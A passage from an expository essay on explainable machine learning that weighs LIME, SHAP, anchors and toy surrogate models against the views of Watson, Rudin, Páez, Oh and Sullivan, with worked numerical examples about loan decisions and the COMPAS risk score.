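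A surrogate can also come with a stated limit on where it is valid. The narrow LIME-style surrogate for loan applicant (1,1) breaks the map rule only for the applicant who differs in both features, so a bank could truthfully present its weights with the note "valid if you change one thing at a time".

LIME and SHAP don't produce such notes. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, complains that explanation methods generally report neither the limits of the region they cover nor how well they fit the model inside it. Watson reproduces an example in which a feature's weight is positive, negative or zero depending on the width of the region.

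A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a model's log odds of approval are x³ − x, where x is a person's income minus the applicant's, in units of 10,000. The table gives the slope of the straight line that best fits the model's outputs when incomes are spread evenly over the region.

| Incomes covered | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5,000 of the applicant's | −0.85 | 0.99 |
| Within 10,000 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
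| Within about 12,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Within 20,000 | 1.40 | 0.64 |

According to the first line, a higher income lowers the applicant's odds, which is true of a raise of 5,000 but false of a raise of 20,000. An honest explanation would include the slope of −0.85 and the range where it applies, which is within 5,000 of the applicant's current income.

Watson suggests plotting each weight and its standard error against the size of the region. If they change sharply, readers should treat the linear explanation with caution or abandon it. A standard error for a single region isn't enough, because with enough samples every slope in the table would look precise. The plots would take more computation, and with many features there would be too many to read.

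For SHAP, a range of validity can't be a simple distance from the applicant. Suppose a lender requires three conditions and the reference applicant meets none. SHAP gives each condition a third of the credit for an approval, so its surrogate scores people who miss one condition ⅔ and people who miss two ⅓, although the lender refuses both groups. The surrogate is right about people who miss all three, and its error is largest for people who miss only one, who are the most similar to the approved applicant. It is safer to say only that SHAP values divide up the difference between one prediction and a stated background, and predict nothing about anyone else.

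Another advantage of the gas law is that once physicists know B for a gas at a given temperature, they can work out the law's range for any volume. LIME's users have to measure its range again for each explanation. Gaudel and colleagues found that the best widths for three inputs to the same network differed by a factor of 200. Anchors come closest to giving a range, since their conditions define who is covered and their precision limits the exceptions.

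### Testing an explanation severely

Measuring the error in a region doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. Watson borrows an answer from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. On her account, passing a test supports a claim only if the test is *severe*, meaning that the claim would probably have failed it if the claim were false. A severe test has to limit the risk of both failing a good explanation and passing a bad one.

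Suppose a bank considers 97% agreement good and 90% bad. It tests a surrogate on 20 cases and accepts up to two mismatches. A bad surrogate would pass this test 68% of the time, so passing is weak evidence that a surrogate is good. With 200 cases and a limit of 12 mismatches, a bad surrogate would pass about 3% of the time and a good one would fail less than 1% of the time.

Because of the base-rate problem, a surrogate that ignores every feature can pass a test of overall agreement, however many cases the tester uses. Passing this test therefore can't support the claim that an explanation has found the relevant features. Separate pass marks for approvals and refusals would make the test more severe.

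Watson also points out that companies offer LIME and SHAP as a reason to trust a black box, even though developers have usually tested the black box on new data and have not tested the explanation. In 2022, Watson found very few methods that estimated their own error rates, one of which was Anchor. Koriche and colleagues have since proved an error bound for short linear explanations.

### Matching outputs for different reasons

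The map rule can also be too weak. Rudin describes a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether released prisoners will be arrested again. In the available data, race is correlated with both. A surrogate could therefore predict the model's outputs fairly accurately with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black", which would be a false account of what the model does.

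Rudin thinks something similar happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so race may have helped the linear model approximate a pattern it couldn't fit exactly. Rudin claims only that ProPublica's model couldn't show whether COMPAS depends on race. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

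This objection applies most directly to surrogates fitted to real records. Marginal SHAP and LIME's usual method for tabular data change features separately, so they can vary race while keeping age and criminal history fixed. If the model doesn't use race, its output won't change, and the exact marginal SHAP value for race will be zero. Conditional SHAP keeps the correlation between race and the other features, so it can give race a nonzero value even when the model doesn't use it.

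SHAP has a similar problem, since it gives the same explanation for applicant (1,1)'s approval at both lenders, although their rules differ. More generally, high-fidelity explanations can mislead users because fidelity doesn't determine which features the explanation presents or what people infer from them.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Páez proposes a different standard in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*. The paper is about *toy surrogate models*, which are decision trees or rule lists small enough for a non-expert to follow. Unlike LIME and SHAP, these models describe a whole black box.

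Páez denies that these surrogates are minimalist idealizations. A minimalist model must identify the features that really made the difference, but many surrogates with different features may match a black box equally well. They also aren't temporary simplifications of the kind physicists may hope to remove when computers improve, because adding all the missing detail to a surrogate would only recreate the black box.

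The argument from many equally good surrogates is weaker than it looks. Páez supports it with a remark about models trained to predict events in the world, where nobody knew the true rule. A surrogate instead approximates a black box that testers can run as often as they like, so they can reject a surrogate that relies on features the black box ignores. Two different explanations can also both be correct. In the animal classifier that Ignatiev and colleagues studied, one sufficient explanation of the pit viper's label included its tail and another included its venom.

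For Páez, a surrogate is valuable if it helps people use the black box successfully, for example by predicting what would happen if an input changed. This requires a reasonable match and a study with real users. In one such study, people who saw a decision tree extracted from a model of diabetes risk answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly than people who saw a list of rules. Tests like this are uncommon. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse a decision. Only 36 of those papers included a user study.

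Usefulness doesn't replace the map rule as completely as Páez suggests. If people in a user study have to predict a black box's decisions, a surrogate whose outputs often differ from the black box's will lead them to wrong answers. The study also tests whether people read the explanation correctly.

Páez is more critical of LIME and SHAP, arguing that people can't understand why a model made one decision unless they already have some idea of how it works overall. Günther and colleagues support a version of this with proofs that SHAP explanations can be informative only if the reader knows a limit on the model's complexity.

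Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends the use of post-hoc explanations in scientific research. Human experts often make good decisions and then explain them inaccurately, but people still learn from them. Oh argues that explanations of AI models can likewise have *bounded factivity*, meaning they are true within stated and tested limits. In medicine, for instance, an explanation might suggest that a model relies on a biological mechanism, and researchers could then look for evidence of that mechanism in patients.

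Oh also replies to Rudin that interpretable models are simplifications too, since no model captures the world completely. This overlooks a difference that matters to a refused applicant. An interpretable model lets the applicant read the rule that produced the refusal, however poorly that rule describes the world, while a surrogate for a black box gives the applicant a rule that didn't produce it.

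Oh's defence covers only predictive models in science, and it excludes explanation methods that do no better than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP did about as badly as random guessing at showing how small changes to a feature affect a model's output, so the defence doesn't support using SHAP for that purpose.

### Combining several imperfect explanations

If no single surrogate is good enough, people could use several. Philosophers call this *multiple-model idealization*. Chemists, for example, describe molecules with both valence bond and molecular orbital models, although the two make incompatible assumptions. The reasoning is that no single model can be as accurate, general and simple as scientists would like, so they use several, each covering what another misses. A result that several models share is also less likely to depend on the false assumptions of any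 one of them.

Sullivan suggests combining LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations in this way, so that each could meet a less demanding rule. The combination might also be harder to manipulate, because attacks designed to fool LIME didn't work on SHAP. However, attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME.

Sullivan sees two problems. Someone has to decide how to combine conflicting explanations, and several explanations at once can confuse and overload people.

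Explanation methods often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees mostly meant that the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all thought the sizes of the numbers couldn't be compared, because LIME returns coefficients and SHAP returns shares of a prediction.

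Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on the slope of a model's output. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top patches and gave the same rank to 85%. Using the same patches probably increased their agreement.

The scores depend heavily on how strict the measure is. If one method ranks five features A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, C, D, E, A, they share all five features but have a rank agreement of zero. Overlap can also be high by chance. The data on defendants had only seven features, so two methods that each picked five at random would share 71% of their picks on average. A high overlap there is therefore weak evidence of agreement.

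Data scientists have no settled way to resolve these conflicts. In a second study, 14 people said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear approach, and two used another measure such as fidelity. The reported 86% who relied on rules of thumb or were unsure are the 12 people in the first two groups. When participants had to choose between conflicting explanations, they often preferred the one that matched their intuition. That defeats one purpose of explaining a model, which is to find out when it relies on something nobody expected.

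Two measures can conflict without either being wrong. Watson argues that marginal measures describe the model and conditional measures describe the world it was trained on, so an auditor should choose the one that fits the question. Averaging conflicting scores can produce a number that describes neither. For example, the refused applicant with high income and high debt has a SHAP value of +⅛ for income and a corrected score of 0, and the average, 1/16, has no clear meaning.

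Agreement between explanation methods can also mislead if the methods share a weakness. For an exclusive-or model, SHAP and an equal-weight LIME fit both assign zero to the two features, whereas a counterfactual explanation would show that changing either one reverses the decision. Combining methods that make different kinds of errors is therefore more useful than combining several that add up separate feature contributions.

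Sullivan thinks multiple-model idealization may be useful only to engineers who audit models, because of the risk of overload. A bank could still use it internally. Its staff could compare several methods, investigate conflicts between them with further runs of the model, and send the applicant a single reason that survived these checks.

### Replacing the black box

Rudin's solution is to use a model that people can read. Rudin argues that, for tables with meaningful features, such models are often just as accurate, contrary to the usual objection. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, yet a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts new arrests equally well. The simpler model may also be safer in practice, because if people have a 1% chance of entering each item wrongly, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake.

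Two of Páez's examples of toy surrogate models also support Rudin, because researchers trained them on data about the world rather than on a black box's outputs. One, developed on 165,000 bail cases, used only a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court and did as well as random forests with 64 features.

Not everyone accepts that readable models can generally replace black boxes. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, many real problems are too complex for readable models, and some argue that doctors should use whatever technology gives the best average outcomes, even if it is opaque. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* sides with Rudin and calls the superiority of black boxes a myth. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes decision might require a black box, but had not encountered one.

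A lender can test this on its own data by training a readable model and a black box and comparing their accuracy on new applicants. If the readable model does as well, the lender has little reason to use the black box with LIME or SHAP, even if the explanations are good. If the black box is clearly more accurate, the lender has to weigh the extra accuracy against the errors in the explanations, which requires measuring both.
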